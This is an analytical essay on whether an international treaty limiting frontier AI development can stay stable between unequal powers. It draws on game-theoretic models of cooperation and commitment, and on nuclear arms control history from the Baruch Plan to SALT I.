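# Can an AI treaty between unequal powers be stable? Theory and historical cases

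## What does it mean for a treaty between unequal powers to be stable?

In an AI treaty, states would agree to limit how they develop the most capable AI systems. One common proposal is to cap the amount of computation that any developer in a member state may use to train a system. No states have signed such a treaty, and the states that would need to sign are far from equal. The United States builds the strongest systems, China is some months behind, and most other countries build nothing comparable.

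Some practical questions come before any legal ones. Would the leader (the state ahead) give up part of its lead? Would the follower (the state behind) accept limits that might keep it behind for good? If both signed, would both still comply once one of them saw a chance to gain by cheating? Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the capability gap between leader and follower, and puts that gap at about seven months.

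### Why nobody can enforce it from above

Within a country, a firm that breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the court can call on the police. States have only parts of such a system. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Political scientists call this lack of a government above governments "anarchy." *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) starts from this condition, and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) treats the lack of an outside enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties.

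No higher authority can compel a great power to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so serves its interests better than breaking it. A state may comply to avoid retaliation, to protect its reputation, or because it fears what the treaty prevents.

Some treaties set up tribunals. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, describe a real choice between self-enforcement and coercion by a third party. But a tribunal may still need one of the parties to enforce its ruling. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and two panels ruled against the United States, which kept the tariffs anyway. WTO rules then allowed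 the EU to respond with its own tariffs, and it chose politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. The ruling made retaliation lawful, but the threat of retaliation got the tariffs lifted, and it probably helped that the EU was a large enough market for its tariffs to hurt the United States.

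Weapons agreements look much the same. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that legal status makes little difference to whether states comply, and that states hold back mainly because they expect rivals to answer a violation in kind. They draw partly on James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. Finke expects that under an AI treaty with no technical means of stopping a cheat, material penalties would be minor and reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply. That seems a weak basis for a treaty, and Finke adds that the value of reputation depends on uncertain future gains from trade.

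### Joining, complying, lasting

People who call a treaty stable can mean quite different things, and it helps to pull them apart into three tests:

- Participation: do the necessary states join?
- Compliance: do they keep the terms?
- Durability: does the agreement survive a change in power?

The tests of participation and compliance come from Barrett, who insists that a treaty must pass both while also requiring something substantial. A treaty that requires little can pass them too easily. Almost every state joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required some cuts, but the United States stayed out, and Canada joined and then exceeded its emissions target by about 30 per cent.

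Which states are "necessary" depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves formally that no single number of countries fits every problem. Three are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. But self-enforcing cooperation among 200 or so countries works only when the gains from it are small. An AI treaty may not need that many countries at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far beyond human ability, makes the United States and China the initial members of its governing council and leaves room for others. Lamberth and Scharre note that Cold War arms control was easier because only two superpowers had to agree.

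A treaty's durability differs from compliance with it. A state that gives notice under a withdrawal clause and then leaves has complied, but the treaty may still collapse. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. Members would then want to be free to respond. Finke suggests a four-month notice period, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Even without a withdrawal clause, international law lets a state leave a treaty under narrow conditions when circumstances change fundamentally, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up is a likely case for this rule.

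### Five ways to be unequal

"Unequal" also needs a definition. The obvious meaning is a difference in present power, or what each state can do today in the field that the treaty limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines computing power, research progress and national income into a single gap, but a state can be ahead on chips and behind on researchers.

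A treaty's stability can depend more on how the balance of power is changing than on the current balance. A follower that is catching up quickly may promise not to press a future advantage, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has the advantage. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would accept today fails because one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build their model around this shift. Once one state has armed successfully, it can expect to do better in a conflict, so the other must offer it a better settlement. The other state may therefore prefer to act before the first has armed.

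A state's outside option is what it can expect without an agreement. This depends only partly on the state's power. The state leading a dangerous AI race may have a poor outside option, since winning does not help if it loses control of what it has built. A weak state may have a good one if others can do little to punish it for staying out.

States also differ in how badly they would suffer if the problem went unsolved and in how much they would value winning. Roussel and colleagues treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a harm to developer and rival alike. But governments act on the danger they perceive, and two governments can see very different levels of danger in the same evidence.

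Verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, always exposes something more. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help in attacking it. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal needs enough transparency to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and that sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. A state with secret weaknesses, or with a government that fears foreign agents, can risk more by allowing inspections than a state whose rivals already know most of its secrets.

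Two states can be equal on one of these and far apart on another. They may have the same computing power today, for example, while one doubles its stock every year and the other can't buy chips.

### Two games that look alike

Much of the argument about AI treaties depends on which of two simple games the rivals are playing. In both, two states choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each cell of the tables gives state A's payoff and then state B's, and the numbers only show how much each state likes each outcome.

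The trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt, looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), with the 0 and the 2 swapped because the printed table has them reversed for the game the paper describes. A does best by restraining if B restrains (10 against 2) and by racing if B races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

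Now change a single payoff. Let the state that races alone get 12 instead of 2, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. They end at 1 each, though both would prefer 10.

The difference matters because the two games need different treaties. In a trust dilemma, verification can be enough, because each side wants to hold back once it is convinced that the other is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to cheat even when it knows the other is holding back. The treaty therefore has to change the payoffs with penalties or rewards, or the rivals have to meet repeatedly, so that cheating now would lose them cooperation later. Fearon points out that the conditions that make an agreement easier to enforce can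 also make it harder to reach, because the longer a deal will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms. Repetition also deters cheating only if there is time to retaliate. There would be none if a breakout, a rapid or secret move beyond the treaty's limits, gave one side a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on which payoffs are counted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as one. It defines each state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a factor for the intensity of the rivalry, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula leaves out catastrophe, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that choice. Katzke and Futerman, who include catastrophe, argue that if superintelligence really would give its owner military dominance, then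 racing towards it invites a preventive attack, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, and no informed state should want to race alone. Their conclusion depends just as heavily on their payoffs. Fearon complained that, with such games in general, most of the effort goes into arguing over what the states' preferences are.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, explain more by letting the risk of disaster vary. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, as in the trust dilemma. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

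Both tables also assume that the players are alike, which is exactly what is in doubt here. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple way to bring the inequality back in. Give the cooperative outcome a value of 1. Let W be the value of winning the race, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the state which breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation is then stable if

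W × (1 − p) × q < 1

With W at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as q stays below about 74 per cent. When deciding whether to join, a leader can replace q with its current chance of winning. If that chance is 80 per cent, racing is worth 1.08, more than the agreement's value of 1, so the leader stays out. If the risk of catastrophe rises to 20 per cent, racing is worth only 0.96, so the leader joins. At the original 10 per cent risk, the follower could instead offer concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to other humans than to an uncontrolled AI, which makes racing more tempting than the formula implies, particularly when the risk is low.

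### The parity thesis and its rival

The parity thesis is the claim that an agreement between rivals lasts only if they are roughly equal in the kind of power the agreement covers. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) lists a version of it among the common assumptions of American arms control debates and rejects it.

In its strongest form, the thesis is that a treaty between rivals can be stable only if they are equal in the relevant kind of power. Two states with very different economies can still be equal in warheads, for example. Lasting alliances between large and small states don't refute the thesis, because allies aren't rivals. Failed agreements between equals don't refute it either, because it makes parity necessary, not sufficient. The argument is that a leader accepting a freeze gives up gains it could otherwise expect, while a follower accepting one agrees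 to stay inferior and will want to leave as soon as it is strong enough. Equals have neither reason to object, and each can punish the other for cheating.

According to *The Balance of Power in International Law*, earlier generations of jurists saw an equilibrium between states as either part of international law or a precondition for it, though never unanimously. E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* attributes to Morgenthau, a leading realist, the related view that international law exists only because it serves states' interests and because power is spread among them in a certain way.

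The main rival view puts more weight on the interests. On this view, the terms of a treaty must fit the parties' power, but the power itself need not be equal. Something else can do the job of balance:

- a side payment, meaning money, technology, access or another benefit that makes joining and complying worthwhile
- protection, where the stronger state defends a weaker one that gives up a capability
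- exclusion, where outsiders lose something valuable, as they do with the WTO's lower trade barriers
- a shared danger that frightens the leader as much as the follower

Egel and Vaynman add that a leader may want arms control because it preserves an advantage, and that the weaker side may accept because the alternative is worse. Their examples include the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany. Versailles is good evidence that states sign unequal treaties, but not that such treaties last.

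The two views often predict the same thing. If equals sign equal limits and one of them then pulls ahead, both views predict trouble, one because parity is gone and the other because the terms no longer fit. They differ on unequal treaties between unequal rivals. Under the parity thesis, such a treaty should eventually fail, however well it is drafted, while under the rival view it can last as long as the payment, protection, exclusion or shared danger that substitutes for balance. The rival view is harder to test, because anyone can claim in hindsight that a surviving treaty's terms must have fitted. A fair test requires identifying the substitute first, then checking whether the treaty weakened when that substitute did.

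## Why would an agreement depend on parity?

The usual argument for parity rests on retaliation. If the main penalty for cheating is that the other side ends its own restraint, a state much stronger than its rival has less to fear and little reason not to cheat. Game theory makes this argument precise, but the precise version supports parity less than one might expect.

### How much the future has to matter

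Take two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma who face the same choice every year: restrain or race. Both follow a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger. Each restrains until the other cheats, then races for ever. Three yearly payoffs matter to each state:

- temptation (T), which it gets by cheating while the other side complies
- cooperation (C), which it gets while both comply
- punishment (P), which it gets once the agreement has collapsed

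Let w be the weight that the state puts on next year compared with this year, somewhere between 0 and 1. Complying for ever is worth C / (1 − w). Cheating brings T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + wP / (1 − w). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

w ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

If both states have payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, each needs a weight of (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.50.

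P is a state's outside option, so a stronger state has a higher P. If P is 2.5 for the strong side and 0.5 for the weak side, and the other payoffs stay the same, the strong side needs to put a weight of 2 / 2.5, or 0.80, on next year to comply, while the weak side needs only 2 / 4.5, or 0.44. If both put a weight of 0.7 on next year, the weak side complies and the strong side cheats, as the parity thesis predicts.

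But the example gave both sides equal terms, with each getting 3 of the 6 a year that cooperation produces. The game doesn't require that split. If the treaty moves 0.57 a year from the weak side to the strong side, perhaps by giving the strong side a higher ceiling, the strong side gets 3.57 and the weak side 2.43. Both sides then need a weight of at least 0.57, so the agreement holds again at 0.7.

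In fact, once the terms can move, inequality drops out of this example altogether:

| Payoffs without a deal | Best split of the 6 | Weight each side needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 3.4 and 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 and 0.5 | 3.57 and 2.43 | 0.57 |

The required weight depends on the sum of the two no-deal payoffs, however unevenly the states share it. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain between unequal states that would both do badly without one than between equals that would manage without it. This result assumes that the states can transfer gains between them without loss and that both face the same temptation to cheat. If cheating would bring the strong side 6 instead of 5, that side would need a weight of 0.69 to keep to the 3.57 terms.

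A shift in power after the signing is the larger problem. If the strong side's no-deal payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.4 while the terms still give it 3.57, it complies only if it gives future payoffs a weight of at least 1.43 / 1.6, or 0.89. At 0.7, it cheats. New terms of about 3.95 for the strong side and 2.05 for the weak side would bring the weight each side needs to 0.66. But the weak side would have to accept another cut, and it might reasonably wonder how many more would follow.

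Fearon's 1998 article derives the same condition but replaces the "year" with the lag between cheating and the other side's response. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a state that needs a weight of 0.50 will comply even if it could cheat for almost seven years before anyone reacted. The limit falls to about two years for a state that needs 0.80 and about one year for a state that needs 0.89. Fast detection can therefore save a treaty whose terms fit the balance of power badly, as long as retaliation still hurts when it comes.

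Fearon measures a state's power on an issue by how little it loses without a deal. He finds that equal terms are the easiest to enforce between equals. But the weaker a state is, the more lopsided a deal it will tolerate, because it would lose more without one.

### Benefits that mirror power

International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether equal power makes war less likely. The balance-of-power school thinks it does, because equals restrain each other's demands. The preponderance-of-power school thinks the opposite, because a dominant state can get its way without fighting and its weaker rival would be foolish to fight. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that both effects operate together. As a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

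To find the net effect, Powell models two states bargaining over territory. State 1 holds a share q of it and would win a war with probability p. The states take turns making offers, and either can accept, refuse or attack. Both know p, but neither knows how much the other would suffer from fighting.

A state is dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting, after costs, than it has now. At most one of two rival states can be dissatisfied. If the satisfied state knew its rival's costs of fighting, it would concede just enough to prevent an attack. Because it has to guess those costs, it offers somewhat less than would be safe, and the rival sometimes attacks.

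Powell works out a case in which both states are neutral towards risk and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Write d for the gap between p and q. The probability of war is then

d − d²

until d reaches one half, after which it stays at 25 per cent.

Suppose State 1 has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war and holds 70 per cent of the territory. The gap between the two figures is zero, and so is the risk of war. If State 2 catches up until each has an even chance of winning, but the territory stays divided as before, the gap grows to 0.2 and the probability of war rises to 16 per cent. Parity makes war more likely here because State 2 is now strong enough to demand more than 30 per cent of the territory.

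The 16 per cent comes from Powell's assumption about costs. His main finding, that war is least likely when the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power, holds for any states that are neutral or averse to risk. It may also explain why the statistical studies disagree, since they generally didn't account for how benefits were already distributed. Some found that equal power was safer, some found that a preponderance of power was safer, and one found that the answer changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

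Powell's model is about war, and breaking a treaty is not the same as starting a war. The analogy seems fair where the benefits being divided are quotas and a state loses something by breaking the treaty to seek a better quota. But the model also assumes that there are only two states, that their power is fixed, and that no settlement makes either one stronger. An AI treaty could violate all three assumptions.

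### A promise the stronger side cannot make

Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational governments go to war instead of settling. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

He gives two main answers. One is that states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to bluff. The other is that they face a commitment problem, where a promise made today would not hold later. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided, because states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another issue.

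A small example shows how a commitment problem works. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 10 in total, 1 this year and 9 over all later years. If A fights today, it has an 80 per cent chance of taking everything. By next year B will have grown stronger, and A's chance will have fallen to 20 per cent. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, whenever it happens.

If A fights now, it expects 8 − 0.5, or 7.5, and B expects 1.5. Both would do better by dividing the 10 so that A gets 7.8 and B gets 2.2. But most of A's share would have to come later, when A could win only 20 per cent of the remaining 9 by fighting. A would then expect 1.8 − 0.5, or 1.3, from a fight, so B would have no reason to give it more. Even if B gives A all of the 1 available this year, A can count on only 2.3 in total. A therefore fights, although B would gladly have promised it 7.8.

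Fearon therefore argues that preventive war happens because the rising state can't bind itself, not just because growth is uneven. Better intelligence would not solve this problem, and Powell (2004) stresses that such bargains can break down even when each side knows everything about the other.

Today's inequality matters little here. The problem is a large, fast shift in power, which equals can face as easily as unequal states. Suppose A and B have even chances of winning this year, but B expects to be far ahead next year. A gets 4.5 by fighting now and 2.3 by waiting, so it still fights. If A's chance of winning instead slips only from 80 to 78 per cent, B can concede enough this year to keep A from fighting.

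Sometimes the agreement itself shifts the balance of power. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) studies disputes over objects such as territory, where gaining some now strengthens a state in later bargaining. Computing power looks like another such object. A follower that gives up chips under a treaty also loses some of its future bargaining power, and a leader that pauses may let the follower catch up.

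The threat of retaliation can fail in these cases because complying, or being cheated once, may leave a state too weak to retaliate. The punishment payoff in the repeated game is then no longer fixed, and the calculation above no longer holds. Fearon's 1998 article treats the fear of "relative gains" in the same way. A state that turns down a profitable deal because its rival would profit more is usually afraid of what the rival will do with the extra power. If the two could divide the gains without changing their bargaining positions, the state would have no reason for this fear.

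*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to the race for superintelligence and predicts that the commitment problem will be the more dangerous. That seems right if the first state to build it would gain an overwhelming advantage, because almost no promise made beforehand would then hold.

### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

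In the repeated game, caring more about the future always makes cooperation easier to sustain. Fearon objected in 1998 that the game leaves out the bargaining that has to happen before cooperation can begin.

If both sides of the unequal pair with no-deal payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5 put a weight of 0.6 on next year, they can sustain only deals that give the strong side between 3.5 and 3.7, which leaves little to argue about. At a weight of 0.8, the range runs from 3.0 to 4.6. Many more treaties would hold, and each side has a reason to wait for one that favors it more.

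Fearon models the waiting as a war of attrition over two possible deals, in which both sides hold out until one gives in. More patient states have more reason to hold out, because the prize is the difference between the deals in every future year and because waiting hurts them less. In the slowest equilibrium of one of his examples, the states take an average of one year to agree if they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and two years if they discount it at 5 per cent. He doesn't claim that every durable treaty leads to a standoff, and bargaining models that allow compromise offers give mixed results.

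Trade talks fit the pattern well. In the Kennedy Round, which concluded in 1967, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times, each waiting for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Both sides expected the rules to bind them for years, so they had reason to bargain hard over the details.

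In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses each year without a deal, but not how much its rival loses. The losses lie between 1 and 2. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a state that loses 2 a year concedes at once, one that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 for about seventeen. Fearon attributes the standoff to uncertainty about which state is stronger. If so, a gap in strength that is plain to both governments might speed up a treaty that near-equals would haggle over for years.

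The parity thesis is also hard to test on history, because states that expect a deal to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously. A list of treaties and negotiations therefore leaves out the cases where fear of cheating mattered most.

### Who chooses the deal

Stephen Krasner argued in a 1991 article on global communications that fear of cheating obstructs cooperation less often than disagreement over which deal to adopt. In his account, several deals would leave every state better off, but states rank them differently, and the more powerful states get their choice. Fearon's model supports this view, since the state that loses less from delay can hold out longer and get the terms it prefers. The resulting agreement is unequal, but the weaker state still has reason to keep it.

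When more than two states are involved, strong states have another way to get a weaker one to join. Suppose a country now has a payoff of 3, and two larger countries make a pact without it. Its payoff falls to 1 if it stays out and 2 if it joins. It joins voluntarily and complies, though it is worse off than before the pact. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls the larger countries' advantage "go-it-alone power." They don't have to threaten the third country, because going ahead without it is enough to lower what it gets by staying out.

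Fearon describes a similar case in the 1980s talks over the Single European Act. When negotiations with Britain stalled, France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area. He adds that the risk of exclusion puts pressure only on states that the agreement can do without. The United States and China could proceed with an AI treaty without most other countries, but neither could proceed alone with a treaty meant to restrain the other. So go-it-alone power might explain how a treaty between the two would spread to other countries, but not how they would reach one.

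### What inspections give away

All these models describe monitoring only by its speed or cost. Coe and Vaynman also consider the danger that monitoring poses to the state being monitored.

In their model, the inspectors' government may learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side responded. This is because a state that cheated under perfect monitoring would gain no more than it could have gained without a treaty, and both sides would save the cost of arming. But inspections usually reveal more than compliance, and the additional information matters most when the banned activity is small, resembles civilian work or takes place in a building that holds other secrets.

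Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War suggests that when power is unequal, the weaker side has more to fear from what inspections reveal. The office in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn about his security while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of the most sensitive sites, and American officials took this as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

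Strong states have also resisted inspections. Between the world wars, Britain did so partly because inspections would show how bare its military stores were. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised that it could not accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors might see its stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The two governments agreed on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile plant that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

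Inspections expose a weak state's vulnerabilities to a rival that can strike them, while a leading state risks revealing the knowledge that keeps it ahead. For most weapons the weak state probably runs the greater risk, because an attack or a coup can't be undone, whereas a rival that copies a design still needs years to build it. The risks are closer to equal for AI, where a method that an inspector remembers could be worth months of research.

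AI also looks like a hard case for both. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so entangled that monitoring would require deep access to military and economic secrets.

Greater equality might not ease Coe and Vaynman's problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring the better-equipped follower from a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If heavier monitoring also exposes more secrets, near-parity would make the problem worse.

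### What the parity thesis has to assume

For parity to be necessary, several further things have to be true, and these authors dispute most of them.

One reason an agreement might depend on parity is that the terms of a treaty cannot be adjusted to unequal power. If they can, the stronger side gets a larger share because it needs the deal less, and the deal can hold. Powell's 1996 model and Fearon's 1998 model both contradict the assumption that terms cannot be adjusted. But neither model includes domestic politics, and the assumption might still hold in practice because a government may be unable to win support at home for openly inferior terms.

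The thesis also assumes that a weaker state will leave an unequal deal as soon as it can. Krasner and Gruber would expect it to stay for as long as leaving would make it worse off, even if it resents the terms. They would agree that it may leave once its alternatives improve. But in that case the treaty breaks because the state's position has changed, and a treaty between equals can break for the same reason.

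In the repeated game, the weaker side can deter cheating without parity, contrary to the belief that only an equal can punish it well enough. It needs only enough power to make collapse worse for the strong side than compliance, which can be far short of parity but must be more than nothing. In the example, the weak side would need at least 0.5 of the 6, so the strong side has no reason to sign if it would get 5.5 or more without a deal. Coe and Vaynman also allow for good monitoring to make up for a slow, weak response to cheating, as long as the inspections themselves are safe.

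Fearon's 1995 argument is the best support for the claim that an agreement depends on parity, but it also undermines that claim. He accepts that a state which expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise restraint. The promise fails because of the expected shift in power, so parity on the day of signing gives no protection. A defender of the claim could reply that gaps in AI power tend to widen on their own, because better systems speed up the research that produces their successors. A large gap today would then make a larger one likely later, and negotiators would have to rewrite the terms faster than any of these models requires.

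## Did nuclear arms control have to wait until the Soviet Union caught up?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a system of international control, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972, when the Soviet Union had more long-range missile launchers than the United States, the two countries signed their first agreements to limit their nuclear forces. This history seems to fit the parity thesis unusually well, although other things besides the balance of power changed in those 26 years, and some later treaties failed despite parity.

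### The offer of 1946

Some American officials knew early that the monopoly would be short. In September 1944, the government's senior science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced a detailed plan for international control.

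The panel doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants that rival governments ran themselves. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the panel estimated that a state seizing a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, giving the others about that long to respond. In effect, the panel was trying to design a treaty that would leave countries roughly equal in their ability to build bombs if it broke down.

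But parity would come only at the end of the transition. Wu notes that until then all the working plants would be in the United States, so the Americans would have the advantage if the scheme broke down.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out this order:

1. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
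2. It takes over dangerous activities in stages, and the treaty fixes punishments for violations.
3. Once the whole system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

Baruch gave no dates. He also insisted that no great power be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

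The plan's first step was already a problem for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. The plan asked them to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could stop partway having given up very little. It was also a commitment problem, because the United States would have to scrap its bombs only after the survey had shown it how far behind the Soviet Union was.

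Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. This time the Americans would have to disarm first and trust that inspections would follow. Wu adds that the Soviets admitted there could be no guarantee of a second agreement on control.

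Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm. He was reluctant partly because the Soviet Union had the advantage in troops. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union still had huge armies in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a science adviser, argued that giving up the bomb all at once would leave the Soviets militarily superior.

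Neither side changed its position much. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority plan in the Security Council in June 1948, according to State Department records, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Meanwhile, the United States increased its stockpile from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

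### Would a fairer plan have worked?

The reasons Soviet officials gave for refusing largely fit the parity thesis. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand summarises a later Soviet complaint that the authority would be a trust run by the United States, which could always count on a majority of the votes. The Soviet Union expected to have its own bomb within a few years, so it had little reason to accept such an arrangement.

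But these were public arguments, and the private record suggests that better terms would not have changed the Soviet answer. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told an aide to Baruch that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped producing bombs.

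Stalin's decision to build a bomb fits the parity explanation, which predicts that a follower won't sign a treaty until it has caught up. He wanted a bomb largely because the Americans had one.

Distrust of inspection is a stronger rival explanation. In August 1946 Gromyko said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. That autumn a Soviet scientific adviser warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification, and Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. According to the Wilson Center's account, his approval doesn't show that he thought agreement possible or desirable, and Zaidi and Dafoe say he was set against foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. They doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied Washington without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow, a dilemma that Coe and Vaynman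 have modelled.

The Americans were hardly keener. Many officials expected their lead to last, so they saw little to gain by trading it away. As late as 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, described the gap between Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". By mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for the talks and was continuing them for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes of failure. They think parity in both nuclear and conventional forces might have made a symmetric bargain easier to find, but they list it among several distant possibilities, along with a Soviet Union content with junior status and leaders far more afraid of an arms race.

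In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain, banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Each could detect tests in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered two or three, and a complete ban failed. The balance of power was the same in both negotiations, so the need for inspectors seems to explain why only the partial ban succeeded. But the treaty left both arsenals free to grow, so it shows only that very unequal rivals can agree on something modest.

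### Unequal numbers in 1972

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was adding about 250 land-based missiles a year, and the United States had stopped adding any. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in May 1972 to a five-year freeze on missile launchers, usually called SALT I, and to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences. The launcher numbers were openly unequal:

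| Launchers in 1972, built or under construction | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The Soviet Union could go up to 950 submarine launchers and the United States to 710, if they retired older missiles in exchange.

The Soviet lead of 38 per cent was less significant than it looked because the freeze left out several American advantages. The United States had begun fitting several warheads to a single missile, each with its own target, and the Soviets had not yet tested such a system. It also had about three times as many long-range bombers, aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory, and two allies with nuclear weapons. Overall, it had more than twice as many long-range warheads as the Soviet Union. President Nixon's government could also argue that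 the freeze stopped a Soviet build-up without blocking anything the United States had planned to build.

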